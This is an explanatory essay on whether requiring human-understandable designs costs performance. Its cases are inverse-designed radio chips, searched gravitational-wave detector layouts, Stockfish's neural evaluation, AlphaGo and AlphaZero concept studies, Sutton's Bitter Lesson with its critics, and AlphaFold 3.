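Radio-frequency chips send and receive the signals in phones, car radars and satellites. At tens of gigahertz, the shape of the metal around the transistors strongly affects how well power passes from one stage to the next. Engineers usually choose a known shape, such as a spiral, and adjust its dimensions through many slow simulations.

Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University starts with the behaviour it wants and works back to a shape, an approach called inverse design. The group divides the available area into pixels, each either metal or empty. As All About Circuits explains, a neural network takes the pattern as an image and predicts its electromagnetic response, which replaces the slow simulation. The prediction includes the scattering parameters, which give the share of a wave entering at one connection that comes out at each of the others.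 The group then runs an evolutionary search over the patterns, according to *Generated Chip Designs Work in Mysterious Ways*. In outline, if S*(f) is the wanted response at frequency f, and Ŝ(x, f) is the network's prediction for the pattern x, the search looks for the pattern with the smallest total error,

Σ | Ŝ(x, f) − S*(f) |,

added up over all the frequencies of interest.

Such a search is practical only if each test is fast. *Alpha-RF* (2026) reports that a neural network reduced the time to simulate a radio filter from about four minutes to less than a tenth of a second. At those speeds, simulating 10,000 candidates would take four weeks with the ordinary simulator and under 17 minutes with the network.

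*Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* (2023) reports on an amplifier chip from Sengupta's group. The search designed the chip's output matching network, the metal that passes power from the transistors to whatever the amplifier drives. Between 30 and 94 GHz, the amplifier delivered about 47 to 89 milliwatts and converted between 16% and 24.7% of its supply power into extra signal power. In *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design* (2024), Karahan, Liu and colleagues extended the approach to structures that radiate and to complete broadband circuits, producing designs in minutes. Sengupta told ZME Science that humans cannot understand the designs, but that they can work better.

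Sengupta described the group's more recent work in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2026. Boing Boing's summary, *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*, reports that the system learned by playing against itself. A diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators, now produces a structure ready for manufacture in about six minutes. Boing Boing also reports that the prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency. Electronics For You reports only that the layouts matched those of experienced engineers and sometimes outperformed them.

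Either claim depends heavily on the baseline. The 2023 amplifier's efficiency depends on its transistors as well as its pixelated metal, and chips from different laboratories can differ in manufacturing process, area and purpose. A cleaner test would keep these fixed and give an engineer the same computing time to tune a conventional shape. Some structures, though, have no obvious shape to start from. *Dall-EM*, another paper from Sengupta's group, points out that engineers have templates for simple matching networks and symmetrical power dividers, but none for many structures with more complex responses.

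At the University of Southern California (USC), Vinay Chenna and Hossein Hashemi search for chip designs without a neural network. *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (Gruet, 2026) describes their program, which starts from a simple shape such as a spiral and adds or removes metal at random pixels. It runs a full simulation after each change and keeps the change only if performance improves. The program can use up to seven layers of metal, while the earlier Princeton work used one. A single component has 10³²⁴ possible layouts, and Chenna calculated that generating enough examples to train a network would take several decades.

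Tower Semiconductor manufactured the chips with standard processes. The USC amplifiers reached more than 30% efficiency at millimetre-wave frequencies, on chips smaller than a grain of rice. Hashemi, who has designed radio chips for nearly 30 years, said they go beyond what he could design himself and that he cannot explain why. His experience makes this useful evidence, though he is also Chenna's professor and co-developer. His remark also does not show how much of the benefit comes from the strange shapes and how much from trying thousands of them. Engineers might be able to find out by undoing the search's changes one at a time to see which still matter, since it starts from a shape they understand.

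Debugging is harder when no part has a separate function. If an amplifier with a spiral inductor works best at the wrong frequency, an engineer knows roughly how to resize the spiral. With a pixelated layout, the practical remedy is to correct the simulation and rerun the search. That may take only days, but someone must first find the error in the simulation, and the factory must then make a new chip.

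Good prototypes are also weak evidence about yield, the share of manufactured chips that meet the specification. A search that scores only the ideal layout does not select for designs that tolerate slightly misshapen metal or a change in temperature. The ST5 team's method of adding random errors and keeping the worst score could help, but it requires more tests for each candidate. Replacing the simulator with a neural network adds another risk, because the search will favour any pattern that the network wrongly rates as excellent. Checking the final candidates in a full simulation reduces this risk, and the USC method avoids it.

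Some engineers combine search with more familiar shapes. An amplifier from ETH Zürich and Mitsubishi Electric, listed in the programme of the microwave engineering conference IMS, has pixelated, multi-layer metal whose design started from a template.

Automation can also produce a fully conventional chip. *TACS-RF* (Nagulu, 2026) describes a language-model agent that operates industry-standard design software. With some human involvement, it designed a 240–251 GHz transmitter from an oscillator, a frequency doubler, amplifiers, a bow-tie antenna and the networks between them. The transmitter's calculated output, including layout effects, is about 3 to 4 milliwatts for 361 milliwatts of supply power. An engineer can say what each block is for. Comparing this design with a pixelated transmitter that has the same transistors and frequency range would show how much performance, if any, is lost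 by using conventional blocks.

### Gravitational-wave detectors

Gravitational waves are ripples in space-time from events such as the merger of two black holes. The LIGO detectors in the United States detect them by splitting a laser beam between two arms, each four kilometres long. A passing wave changes the lengths of the arms by different amounts, which alters the light where the beams recombine. Extra mirrors recycle the light, and specially prepared "squeezed" light reduces quantum noise. LIGO Voyager is a planned next-generation version.

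In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) searched for entirely different arrangements of lasers, mirrors and beam splitters. Ten optical elements allow more than 100 million arrangements, too many to tune one by one. The researchers therefore simulated a grid of cells, each with a beam splitter surrounded by four mirrors. Making a mirror fully transparent has the same effect as removing it, so the search could move from one arrangement to another by gradually adjusting numerical settings. A three-by-three grid has up to 187 of these settings, and a five-by-five grid has up to 463.

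The program Urania began with thousands of settings and improved 1,000 of them at a time by following the slope of the objective. It chose starting points from the better settings more often and added a little noise to help them escape dead ends. In parallel, it removed parts that had no effect on sensitivity. The search used about 1.5 million processor-hours.

The objective rewarded sensitivity at 100 frequencies and penalised laser power that would overload the optics or the light detectors. When the researchers tested fewer frequencies, the search placed narrow resonances at exactly those frequencies, which would leave a detector insensitive between them. An accurate simulator does not prevent this kind of failure, because the error is in what the objective measures.

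Krenn and colleagues set their baseline with unusual care. They tuned more than 50 parameters of the Voyager design for each frequency range, so that a new arrangement would not win simply because the search had tuned it for that range. The table gives the largest predicted improvement in sensitivity over each version of Voyager.

| Target | Frequencies | Over Voyager as planned | Over Voyager tuned for the target |
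|---|---|---|---|
| General use | 20–5,000 Hz | 6.8 times | 4.2 times |
| Black holes from the earliest stars | 10–30 Hz | 9.5 times | 2.2 times |
| Supernovae | 200–1,000 Hz | 5.0 times | 4.0 times |
| Aftermath of neutron star mergers | 800–3,000 Hz | 9.0 times | 5.3 times |

Comparing the new layout only with the planned detector would have exaggerated its advantage more than fourfold for the earliest black holes, but would have made little difference for supernovae. The table shows peak improvements, and averages across a range can be much lower. The best supernova design is on average 1.6 times as sensitive as the tuned Voyager. That would still multiply the expected number of detections by 3.8, because a more sensitive detector covers a larger volume of space. For neutron star mergers, an average improvement of 4.1 times would multiply detections by almost 69.

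These predictions include quantum noise and noise from the lasers, but not the thermal noise of the mirrors. The researchers calculated thermal noise for simplified versions of their designs and found it unacceptably high in those with short cavities between very light mirrors. They repeated the optimisation with a minimum length of 5 metres instead of 10 centimetres, which allows a wider beam and so reduces the noise. The general-purpose design would still need better mirror coatings to achieve its full advantage at low frequencies. The other gains will also remain uncertain until engineers have studied how to control such detectors and how much light they would lose.

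The search found more than 50 designs that beat the tuned Voyager in simulation, and the researchers explained three of them in detail. To do so, they set each mirror to fully transparent or fully reflective, kept the change if sensitivity barely fell, and removed the spaces that carried little signal. Most of the designs they studied shared an L-shaped layout in which light enters from the far ends of the arms. The general-purpose design sends in light from two 36-watt lasers this way, whereas Voyager has a single 152-watt laser. It also uses a three-kilometre filter cavity to cancel part of the quantum noise, much as in a scheme physicists had already proposed.

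The supernova design sends its signal through a ring of mirrors that contains a 17-metre cavity with two 10-gram mirrors. Light pushes on these two mirrors, and their movement changes the light. To check that this caused the improvement, the researchers gave every mirror in the simulation an infinite mass, so that light could not move them. The signal was about 1,000 times stronger with normal masses than with infinite ones, while the noise was only slightly higher. They recognised the effect as a new, more general form of the "optical spring", which physicists had previously applied to LIGO's standard layout.

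The design for neutron star mergers was the least intuitive of the three. Krenn and colleagues accepted a twofold loss of sensitivity to make it simpler. An understandable version of this design must lose at most that much, and may need to lose less, because part of the simplification was meant to make the detector easier to build. They published the whole collection as the Gravitational Wave Detector Zoo so that other physicists can look for ideas in the designs that remain unexplained.

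## Chess and Go engines against hand-written knowledge

Chess programs allow a cleaner comparison than an evolved antenna and a contractor's helix, which are two whole designs made by different people aiming at different targets. Programmers can swap one component of a chess program, leave the rest alone, and play tens of thousands of games to see which version scores better. In 2020 the volunteers who develop Stockfish, a free program already far stronger than any human player, did this with the component that held most of its chess knowledge.

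### Looking ahead and judging positions

A chess program, usually called an engine, chooses a move by looking ahead. It lists its own legal moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those, and so on. With 25 choices at each turn, six turns give about 250 million lines of play. The engine therefore has to stop long before the end of the game and estimate which side has the better position. A function called the evaluation gives this estimate as a number.

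The engine then works backwards to give each of its possible moves a value, assuming that it will take the highest number available on its own turns and that the opponent will take the lowest. A shortcut called alpha-beta saves most of the work. Once the engine finds one reply that makes a move worse than an alternative it has already examined, it can drop that move without checking the other replies. Chess programmers call the whole process search, although it looks for moves rather than designs.

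Until 2020, people wrote Stockfish's evaluation by hand. The simplest evaluation counts material, with a pawn worth one point, a knight or bishop three, a rook five and a queen nine. Stockfish's developers added terms for the safety of the king, the mobility of the pieces, control of space, threats and much else. In outline, the result was a weighted sum:

evaluation = w₁ × material + w₂ × mobility + w₃ × king safety + …

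The developers chose terms that chess players would recognise, then adjusted the weights by playing test games. This makes the evaluation mostly understandable. A programmer can say what the king-safety term is for and predict that a larger weight will make the engine less likely to expose its king. It is harder to explain a weight's exact value, since the developers kept whichever value won more games.

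The replacement was a small neural network called an NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network"), a type that came from engines for shogi, or Japanese chess. Its inputs are basic facts such as where each piece stands. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation*, the network was trained on millions of positions, each scored by looking a moderate distance ahead. It therefore learned to estimate in one step what the engine would otherwise have to work out by examining further moves. The network has no hand-written term for king safety, and engineers can't identify a weight that represents it.

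### The Elo gains

Chess players measure strength on a scale named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If one player's rating is D points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Equal players each expect 50%, and a lead of 400 points gives 91%.

In August 2020 the Stockfish team reported that the network beat the hand-written evaluation by 92.8 Elo, with ten seconds per side for the game plus a tenth of a second per move. In 60,000 games, the version with the network won 24,193, drew 27,264 and lost 8,543. Counting each draw as half a win, it scored 63%, which matches the expected score for a 92.8 Elo advantage.

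| Comparison | Elo difference | Expected score of the stronger side |
|---|---|---|
| Network against hand-written evaluation, 10-second games, August 2020 | 92.8 | 63.0% |
| The same, 20-second games on eight processor threads | 89.5 | 62.6% |
| New version with the network against Stockfish 11, late August 2020 | 130.4 | 67.9% |
| Network against hand-written evaluation, later documentation | about 250 | 81% |
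| Stockfish with and without its last use of the hand-written evaluation, 2023 | about 2 | 50.3% |

The figure of 130.4 comes from a project test that Uski (2020) quoted in *Why not yet a Stockfish 12 release?*, a forum discussion. It includes gains the developers made by tuning the rest of the engine to suit the network. The estimate of 250 comes from the project's documentation, quoted in the forum post *SF wiki exploration*.

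For three years Stockfish kept the old evaluation for a few positions in which one side was far ahead on material and speed mattered more than accuracy. The developers deleted it in the summer of 2023. According to Stockfish's *Remove classical evaluation*, this removed about a quarter of the program's code and weakened it by roughly 2 Elo. The developers had hoped that the old code would suggest new inputs for the network or improvements to the look-ahead, but neither had happened.

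The network has kept improving since then. In the project's own tests, Stockfish 18 gained up to 46 Elo over version 17, and in 2026 Stockfish 19 gained up to another 44. Version 18 added inputs that record which pieces are under threat, and version 19 added inputs that describe pairs of pawns. The hand-written evaluation had also included a term for threats. Existing chess ideas can therefore still help, but the developers now supply them as plain facts, and training on hundreds of billions of positions determines their value.

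### What the Stockfish figures say about the price

The first result, about 90 Elo, is the cleanest comparison because both versions had the same hardware and time, and the only intended difference was the evaluation. A weak baseline cannot explain the gap, because the developers had spent years tuning the hand-written evaluation and considered it "probably the best of its class". Requiring an evaluation that people understood could still have sacrificed less than 90 Elo at that time, if someone could have written a better one, or more than 90, since the first network was far from the best possible.

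The later figure of 250 Elo is harder to interpret. In the forum thread *Stockfish classical going downhill now* (2020), a user called jhellis3 argued that the network's more accurate evaluation lets the engine discard more lines early, and that a look-ahead tuned this way works less well with the hand-written evaluation. But the retuning apparently did no lasting harm. A user in the thread *Stockfish removes classical evaluation* tried a build of Stockfish 16 with only the hand-written evaluation, and in fast games it seemed 30 to 40 Elo stronger than the last version from before the network. It still ranked among the top 15 engines. A more serious problem with the figure is that the developers froze the hand-written evaluation after 2020 but kept improving the network.

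The size of the gap also depends on the openings used in the test. In the five-second games reported in Stockfish's *Useful data*, version 12, the first with the network, gained about 174 Elo over version 11 with two collections of openings and 217 with a third.

The Elo gap between the network and the hand-written evaluation can also be expressed as computing time. In tests listed on the same page, eight times as much thinking time added roughly 390 Elo in ten-second games and 218 in one-minute games. If every doubling of time adds the same amount, the network's initial gain of 93 Elo was equivalent to having between 1.6 and 2.4 times as much time. In August 2020, an engine using the hand-written evaluation could therefore have kept up by running on a computer about twice as fast. Closing a gap of 250 Elo would take a computer about four to eleven times as fast.

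Part of the network's lead comes from a shortcut that people designed and can fully explain. A chess move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the program updates just the affected sums. When the developers switched this shortcut off in a 2023 version, the engine examined 46% fewer positions per second and lost about 68 Elo.

For many users, the weaker play of an understandable evaluation hardly mattered. Stockfish's developers estimated that Stockfish 11, the last release to rely on the hand-written evaluation alone, could hold its own against the human world champion with a thousandth of the champion's thinking time. Such an evaluation was already good enough to beat any human or to check a grandmaster's analysis, and it fell short only against other engines.

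### Move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 grid to surround territory. Nobody had managed to write a good evaluation for the game by hand. AlphaGo, from the company DeepMind, combined look-ahead with neural networks that suggested moves and estimated who was winning. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist, later used both chess and Go to argue against building human knowledge into programs.

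On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play there. Professionals commentating live could not tell at first whether the move was a mistake.

Go players could explain why AlphaGo's fifth-line move looked like a mistake. They traditionally use the third line to secure territory along the edge and the fourth to build influence towards the centre. A stone that presses down from the fifth line lets the opponent take solid territory underneath it, which most teachers would have called too generous. After the game, players could also point to ways the stone had helped AlphaGo in the centre. But they had no principle that would have led someone to choose that move in that position,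 or that would show where else to try it.

The 1 in 10,000 figure measures how unusual the move was, not how good it was. A single game also cannot show how much the move contributed to the win.

A year later Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, lost 3–0 to a stronger version of AlphaGo and concluded that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes this remark and adds that AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself, beat that version 89–11 within months. An 89% score corresponds to a lead of about 360 Elo points, so the version that beat Ke Jie was still far from perfect play.

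*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that AlphaGo Zero has a rating of 5,185 and that no human has exceeded 3,900. With a gap of 1,285 points, the best human would win about one game in 1,600. That chance is too small to measure directly, so the rating comes from games between programs. The rating describes ordinary play, but researchers have since found unusual strategies that defeat KataGo, another very strong program.

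### Endgame tablebases

Readers can doubt whether move 37 was the best move. Endgame tablebases leave no such doubt about the chess positions they cover, because a tablebase is a file that lists the outcome of every possible position with a small number of pieces.

Programmers compute an endgame table backwards from checkmate. The program first finds every checkmate possible with the given pieces and marks each position from which a player can reach one as a win in one move. It then marks a position as lost if every legal move gives the opponent a win. It repeats both steps from the newly marked positions until it can mark no more, and the remaining positions are draws. Tables now cover all endings with up to seven pieces, including the kings.

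In the longest of these endings, the winning side needs more than 500 moves to force checkmate. Strong players can follow the last part, once the position becomes a familiar win, but the hundreds of moves before that seem aimless. Nobody has found intermediate goals that would let a person choose the next move without the table, though an engineer can learn in an afternoon how the program that built the table works and can prove that every entry is right. The difficulty comes from chess itself, since there may be no shorter explanation of why these moves win.

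This perfect knowledge adds surprisingly little to an engine's strength. According to Stockfish's figures, tables for up to six pieces added 15.8 Elo to version 11 in ten-second games, 7.2 to version 12 and 2.7 to version 15. For version 17.1, the gain was 1.3 Elo, with a margin of error of 1.5. An engine that evaluates positions well and looks far enough ahead can evidently handle most endings that arise in real games without them, and the very long wins are rare.

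### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games or hand-written chess knowledge, and beat the then-current version of Stockfish. Two years later, Stockfish 11 was 150 Elo stronger than the version that lost, so hand-written evaluation still had room to improve. But AlphaZero raised the question of whether a program without human teachers would use ideas that people could recognise.

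McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, tested this with simple statistical models called probes. They took positions from 100,000 human games and recorded the activations of AlphaZero's network, which are the numbers that each of its 20 main layers passes to the next. They then tried to predict a human concept, such as king safety, from a weighted sum of one layer's activations. If z is the list of activations, c the value of the concept and w the list of weights in the probe, they looked for the w that minimised

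(w·z − c)² + λ|w|,

averaged over the training positions. The second term pushes most weights towards zero, so that the probe relies on few activations. The network itself stayed fixed, and the researchers scored each probe on 30,000 positions it had not been fitted to.

The concepts were the parts of Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation and 116 others that the researchers programmed themselves. They repeated the test for every layer and at many points in AlphaZero's training. As baselines, they used probes on the raw board position and on an untrained network.

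Many of the concepts became much easier to predict after about 32,000 of the million training steps. McGrath and colleagues also tried to reproduce the network's evaluation of a position from only the difference in the number of each piece. After 128,000 steps, the best-fitting piece values were close to those beginners learn. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author, compared games between successive versions before seeing these results. He noticed a similar order, with material first and king safety later.

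These findings show that a network can arrive at human concepts without being given them, but not that it uses them. Stockfish's "imbalance" term, for example, was easy to predict from the early layers but contributed almost nothing to AlphaZero's evaluation of a position. The probes also covered only the network, not the look-ahead that AlphaZero adds when it plays.

The later layers were much harder to explain. Accuracy for most concepts stopped rising around the tenth layer, and when the researchers looked for patterns in later layers without choosing concepts beforehand, most of what they found remained unexplained. The match with Stockfish's threats term improved early in training, then worsened as AlphaZero became stronger. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found something similar in a different network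 of grandmaster strength, whose early layers encoded human concepts with up to 85% accuracy but whose deeper layers did so with only 50% to 65%.

Networks trained in the same way may also learn different ideas. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times and looked at its reply to a common opening, the Ruy Lopez. Two of the networks gave one standard reply a probability of around 90%, and the other two gave a similar probability to the main alternative. Grandmasters consider the two replies equally good. An explanation of why one network favours its reply would not apply to a network that favours the other.

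### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

If the unexplained layers contain ideas new to people, perhaps people can learn them. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find such ideas and teach them to four of the world's best players.

They started with positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo apart, disagreed about the best move. For each one, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with lines it had considered and rejected. Let z⁺ₜ be the network's activations after t moves of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ the activations at the same point of a rejected line. The researchers looked for a list of weights v, with as many zeros as possible, such that

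v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ

at every step. Such a v picks out something that is more present throughout the chosen plan than in the alternatives. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.

The next two tests removed most of the candidates. The first checked whether a concept could be taught to another program. The researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right move in positions involving the concept, trained it on examples, and tested whether it improved on new ones. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second test removed 27.1% of the remainder because AlphaZero's games did not account for them better than grandmasters' games did.

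The four grandmasters had all held world championship titles. Each received puzzles for three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept in each round. They first solved one set unaided, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves, and finally solved a new set on the same concepts, without being told what the concepts were.

Together, the four grandmasters solved 25% of the puzzles before the lesson and 47% after it. The first improved from 0 to 5 out of 12, the second from 4 to 7 out of 12, and the third from 3 to 5 out of 12. The fourth went from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15.

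In one puzzle, White can develop a bishop to a good square at once, as the grandmaster did. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, provoking Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then brought it back to that square. The pawn move left Black's king slightly exposed. Several moves later, the exposed king allowed White to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better. Without the pawn move, the sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

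Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the study is small and present it as a proof of concept. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. The researchers report a statistically significant average gain. A cruder test that counts only the rises and falls is less conclusive, because chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 about one time in nine.

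The study also had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves. The grandmasters may just have learned to look for stranger moves, although Schut and colleagues think this is less likely for players who already do so routinely. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the scores do not measure whether the lesson would help anyone win more games.

Even if the grandmasters did learn the concepts, they may not be able to explain them. Schut and colleagues found it hard to name the concepts without oversimplifying, and they concede that it is not obvious what the puzzles for a single concept have in common. A player could learn from examples to find such moves without being able to say what each move is for.

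### Go players after AlphaGo

Evidence from Go covers far more players. *Computers and chess masters* describes work by Choi and colleagues, who found that the quality of professional moves was fairly stable until early 2017, when a free program based on the new methods appeared. Quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off in less than two years, at a gain of two percentage points. Younger players improved much more than older ones.

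Other changes in training could have happened at the same time, so Shin and colleagues looked at Go players in the South Korean army who could not use the software. These players did not improve significantly during this period, while their peers with access did. The army did not pick its players at random, and military life may interfere with practice in other ways, but the comparison still makes it much more likely that the programs caused the improvement.

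In another study, Shin and colleagues asked whether players were also trying new things. Human games from 2018 to 2021 showed much more innovation in the opening and better moves, and the two increases were associated. This suggests that people were doing more than making fewer mistakes in familiar positions. However, the association does not show whether players worked out the new ideas themselves or memorised a program's recommendations and were the first to try them against a human opponent.

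Copying certainly accounts for some of the change. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports on a study that replayed 300 years of human games through a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. Human moves gradually came to match the program's choices more often over the centuries, and the agreement rose steeply after 2017. A player who memorises the program's opening moves will score well on any measure that uses an engine to judge quality. To find out whether players understood the moves, researchers would have to test them in positions where the memorised move no longer works.

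## The bitter lesson as a case against hand-built components

Stockfish's developers replaced their hand-written evaluation with a learned one in 2020. A year earlier, the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, had argued that the same thing happens throughout artificial intelligence. This short essay is the best-known case for the view that people lose a lot of performance by insisting on parts they designed themselves. The argument has three premises:

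1. The cost of computation falls exponentially, so within slightly more time than a typical research project takes, far more of it becomes available.
2. Building in human knowledge of a subject always helps at first, but the gains level off and the built-in parts can even hold back further progress.
3. Search and learning keep improving as computation grows.

Sutton concluded that general methods win by a large margin in the long run. He thought that human knowledge and computation conflict in practice, though they don't have to. They conflict because time spent on one is unavailable for the other, researchers become attached to their approach, and hand-built parts complicate a program in ways that make it harder to scale up.

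### The four histories

Sutton supported the second and third premises with the history of four fields. In 1997 a chess program beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by looking very far ahead on special hardware. Most computer-chess researchers had been building programs that used human understanding of the game, and they objected that "brute force" was not how people play. Go followed the same pattern about 20 years later, with programs that also learned from self-play.

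In speech recognition, DARPA, a US military research agency, sponsored a competition in the 1970s. Some entrants built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a series of unseen states and estimate the probabilities from recordings. The statistical methods won, and deep learning later moved the field further away from built-in knowledge. In computer vision, researchers first wrote programs that looked for edges or simple tube-like solids, or that used hand-designed descriptions of distinctive image patches. Neural networks that learn their own features replaced all of these.

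Not all of the histories fit the usual reading, in which a design people can't understand beats one they can. IBM's Deep Blue, the 1997 chess program, still judged positions with an evaluation that people had written, and a programmer can explain every step of its look-ahead. It beat programs designed to search less. Speech and vision fit the usual reading better, because in those fields what the systems learned replaced what people had written by hand.

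### When the lines cross

A small example shows how the argument works. Suppose a hand-built system scores 60 on some test and a learned system scores 50. Each time the available computation doubles, the hand-built system gains 2 points and the learned one gains 4. After d doublings, their scores are

hand-built = 60 + 2d, learned = 50 + 4d.

The hand-built and learned systems both score 70 points after five doublings, with 32 times the computation they started with. After ten doublings, the learned system leads by 10 points. If each doubling takes two years, the hand-built system stays ahead for a decade. A researcher on a three-year grant would therefore be right to choose the hand-built system every time, even though those choices would leave the field as a whole worse off.

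The result depends on several assumptions, most importantly that the learned system keeps gaining at the same rate. If its gain shrinks by a fifth with every doubling, from 4 points to 3.2 to 2.56 and so on, it closes less than four points of the ten-point gap and then falls further behind. A learned system also needs more data or experience to make use of the extra computation. Self-play provides unlimited experience in Go, but data on a rare disease is limited by the number of patients who have it.

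The test must also leave enough room for improvement. If no system can score above 68, both reach that limit and the learned one never takes the lead. Finally, the hand-built system's developers must not find many new ideas. If they raise its gain from 2 points to 3, the learned system catches up after ten doublings instead of five, which requires 1,024 times the original computation.

Sutton's essay suggests that general methods may overtake hand-built components, but it gives no rates of improvement for any of the four fields, so researchers cannot use it to predict when that would happen.

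### Simple methods and complex contents

Sutton's second general point was that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex". He thought researchers should stop trying to build in simple accounts of space, objects or symmetry, and should build in only the "meta-methods" that can discover such things.

This combines two claims that people often merge. One is that the contents of a learned system are too complex to understand. The other is that the method which produces them is simple and well understood. The basic rule for training a neural network fits on one line:

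w ← w − η∇L(w).

Here w is the list of weights, L(w) is the network's error on its training examples, ∇L(w) is the direction in which that error rises fastest, and η is a small step size. The program repeatedly moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. An engineer can explain every symbol in this rule without being able to explain any of the billions of weights it produces.

Even the method is less well understood than its short formula suggests. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that the training rule finds a solution to the problems a network has seen, but that nothing in the rule makes the solution work well on new ones. He credited good generalisation to researchers, who keep trying different designs until one works. An engineer can therefore fully understand the training rule and still be unable to predict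 how the trained network will behave.

A simple method can also produce legible contents. The same rule can fit a weighted sum of ten named measurements, which anyone can read, much like Stockfish's old evaluation. Conversely, a hand-written program can be illegible if it has accumulated thousands of special cases whose reasons nobody remembers.

The bitter lesson is only indirect evidence of how much performance is lost by requiring designs to be legible, because it compares two ways of working as computation grows, not the best designs of each kind. The 10-point lead after ten doublings is a reported gap between two research programmes. The comparison leaves out a search restricted to legible designs, which might do better than the hand-built system.

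The lesson gives engineers a reason to expect the gap to widen if they use only parts they have designed themselves. If Sutton is right that the contents of a good system are irreducibly complex, keeping systems legible would also mean giving up a lot of performance. But the four histories do not establish that he is right. Researchers failed to write competitive designs by hand, which would also have happened if good legible designs existed but were very hard to find.

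### Brooks's reply and other objections

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson*, about a week after Sutton's essay appeared, that the successful systems still relied on human ingenuity, but in a different place. The image-recognition networks that Sutton praised use convolution, which people designed. It applies the same small filter at every position in an image so that the network can recognise an object wherever it appears. Brooks thought that making a network learn this from examples would take many orders of magnitude more computation.

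People also choose the rest of the network's layout, the training procedure and the data. Brooks described a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. A human driver knows that stop signs are red, but the network had no built-in way to recognise a colour under different lighting. If engineers correct this by collecting and labelling more images, they are still supplying the missing knowledge, but through the labels.

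One reader commented on Brooks's post that both men were right. Learned filters had beaten hand-designed ones, but researchers still needed ways to build in knowledge that would rule out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones. Convolution does this well because it contains no information about stop signs or any other object. Programs can also do some of the remaining work by searching for network layouts. The result is only partly legible, since an engineer can say what convolution is for but not what most of the learned filters do.

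Brooks's other main objection was that comparisons should include money, energy and human effort. He noted that a self-driving car's computers needed about 2,500 watts, while a human brain uses 20. He also cited computer architects who reported that the doubling time for computation on a single chip was moving from one year to twenty. At that rate, the two systems in the example would take a century to meet. Developers can buy more chips instead, but then they pay for each doubling, whereas Sutton's first premise was that computation becomes cheaper. A small robot with a fixed battery may still be better off with a hand-built design, even if a learned one scores higher in a data centre.

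Sutton's four examples are all fields in which general methods had already won, so they cannot show how often hand-built parts remain the better choice. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review of specialised and general-purpose models, describes most of the debate as assertion and isolated demonstrations, and identifies a lack of controlled experiments. Still, Sutton's examples were central problems in AI, and the same reversal in all four is some evidence of a pattern. But he told Patel that the lesson is an observation about 70 years of history and need not apply to the next 70.

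*Epistemic Compression* (2026) argues that the lesson assumes unlimited data from an unchanging world. Where data are scarce and conditions shift, it recommends simple methods that include knowledge of the subject. Sutton agrees that a fixed model will fail when the world changes, but he proposes a system that keeps learning.

### What AlphaFold 3 left out

AlphaFold's developers removed some of its built-in knowledge between versions. AlphaFold 2, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. It gave each amino acid its own frame of reference and described the side chains by the angles of rotation around their chemical bonds. During training, carefully tuned penalties discouraged chemically impossible shapes. The network was also equivariant, meaning that rotating the molecule would rotate the prediction in the same way.

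In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) dropped all of these features. Their program starts with random positions for the atoms and refines them in steps, using a network trained to remove noise from known structures. They also greatly reduced the part that compares a protein with its evolutionary relatives. According to the review *How the technologies behind self‐driving cars, social networks, ChatGPT, and DALL‐E2*, the part that produces the final shape keeps almost nothing that people thought had made AlphaFold 2 successful.

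AlphaFold 3 was more accurate than the previous version on single proteins and on complexes of several proteins, and it improved markedly on antibodies. It could also predict how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and small molecules. On a test of 428 proteins with small molecules attached, it clearly beat Vina, a conventional program for this task, even though only Vina received information from the solved structure. It did not match an RNA prediction contest's best entry, which had help from human experts.

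The developers kept a good deal of structure, so this supports Sutton less strongly than it first appears. Most of the network still consists of 48 blocks, largely unchanged from AlphaFold 2, that process information about pairs of molecular parts. *From structure prediction to ligand–target recognition* describes how these blocks use "triangle" operations, which combine information about different pairs. People designed these operations to reflect a geometric constraint, that the distances from A to B and B to C limit the distance from A to C.

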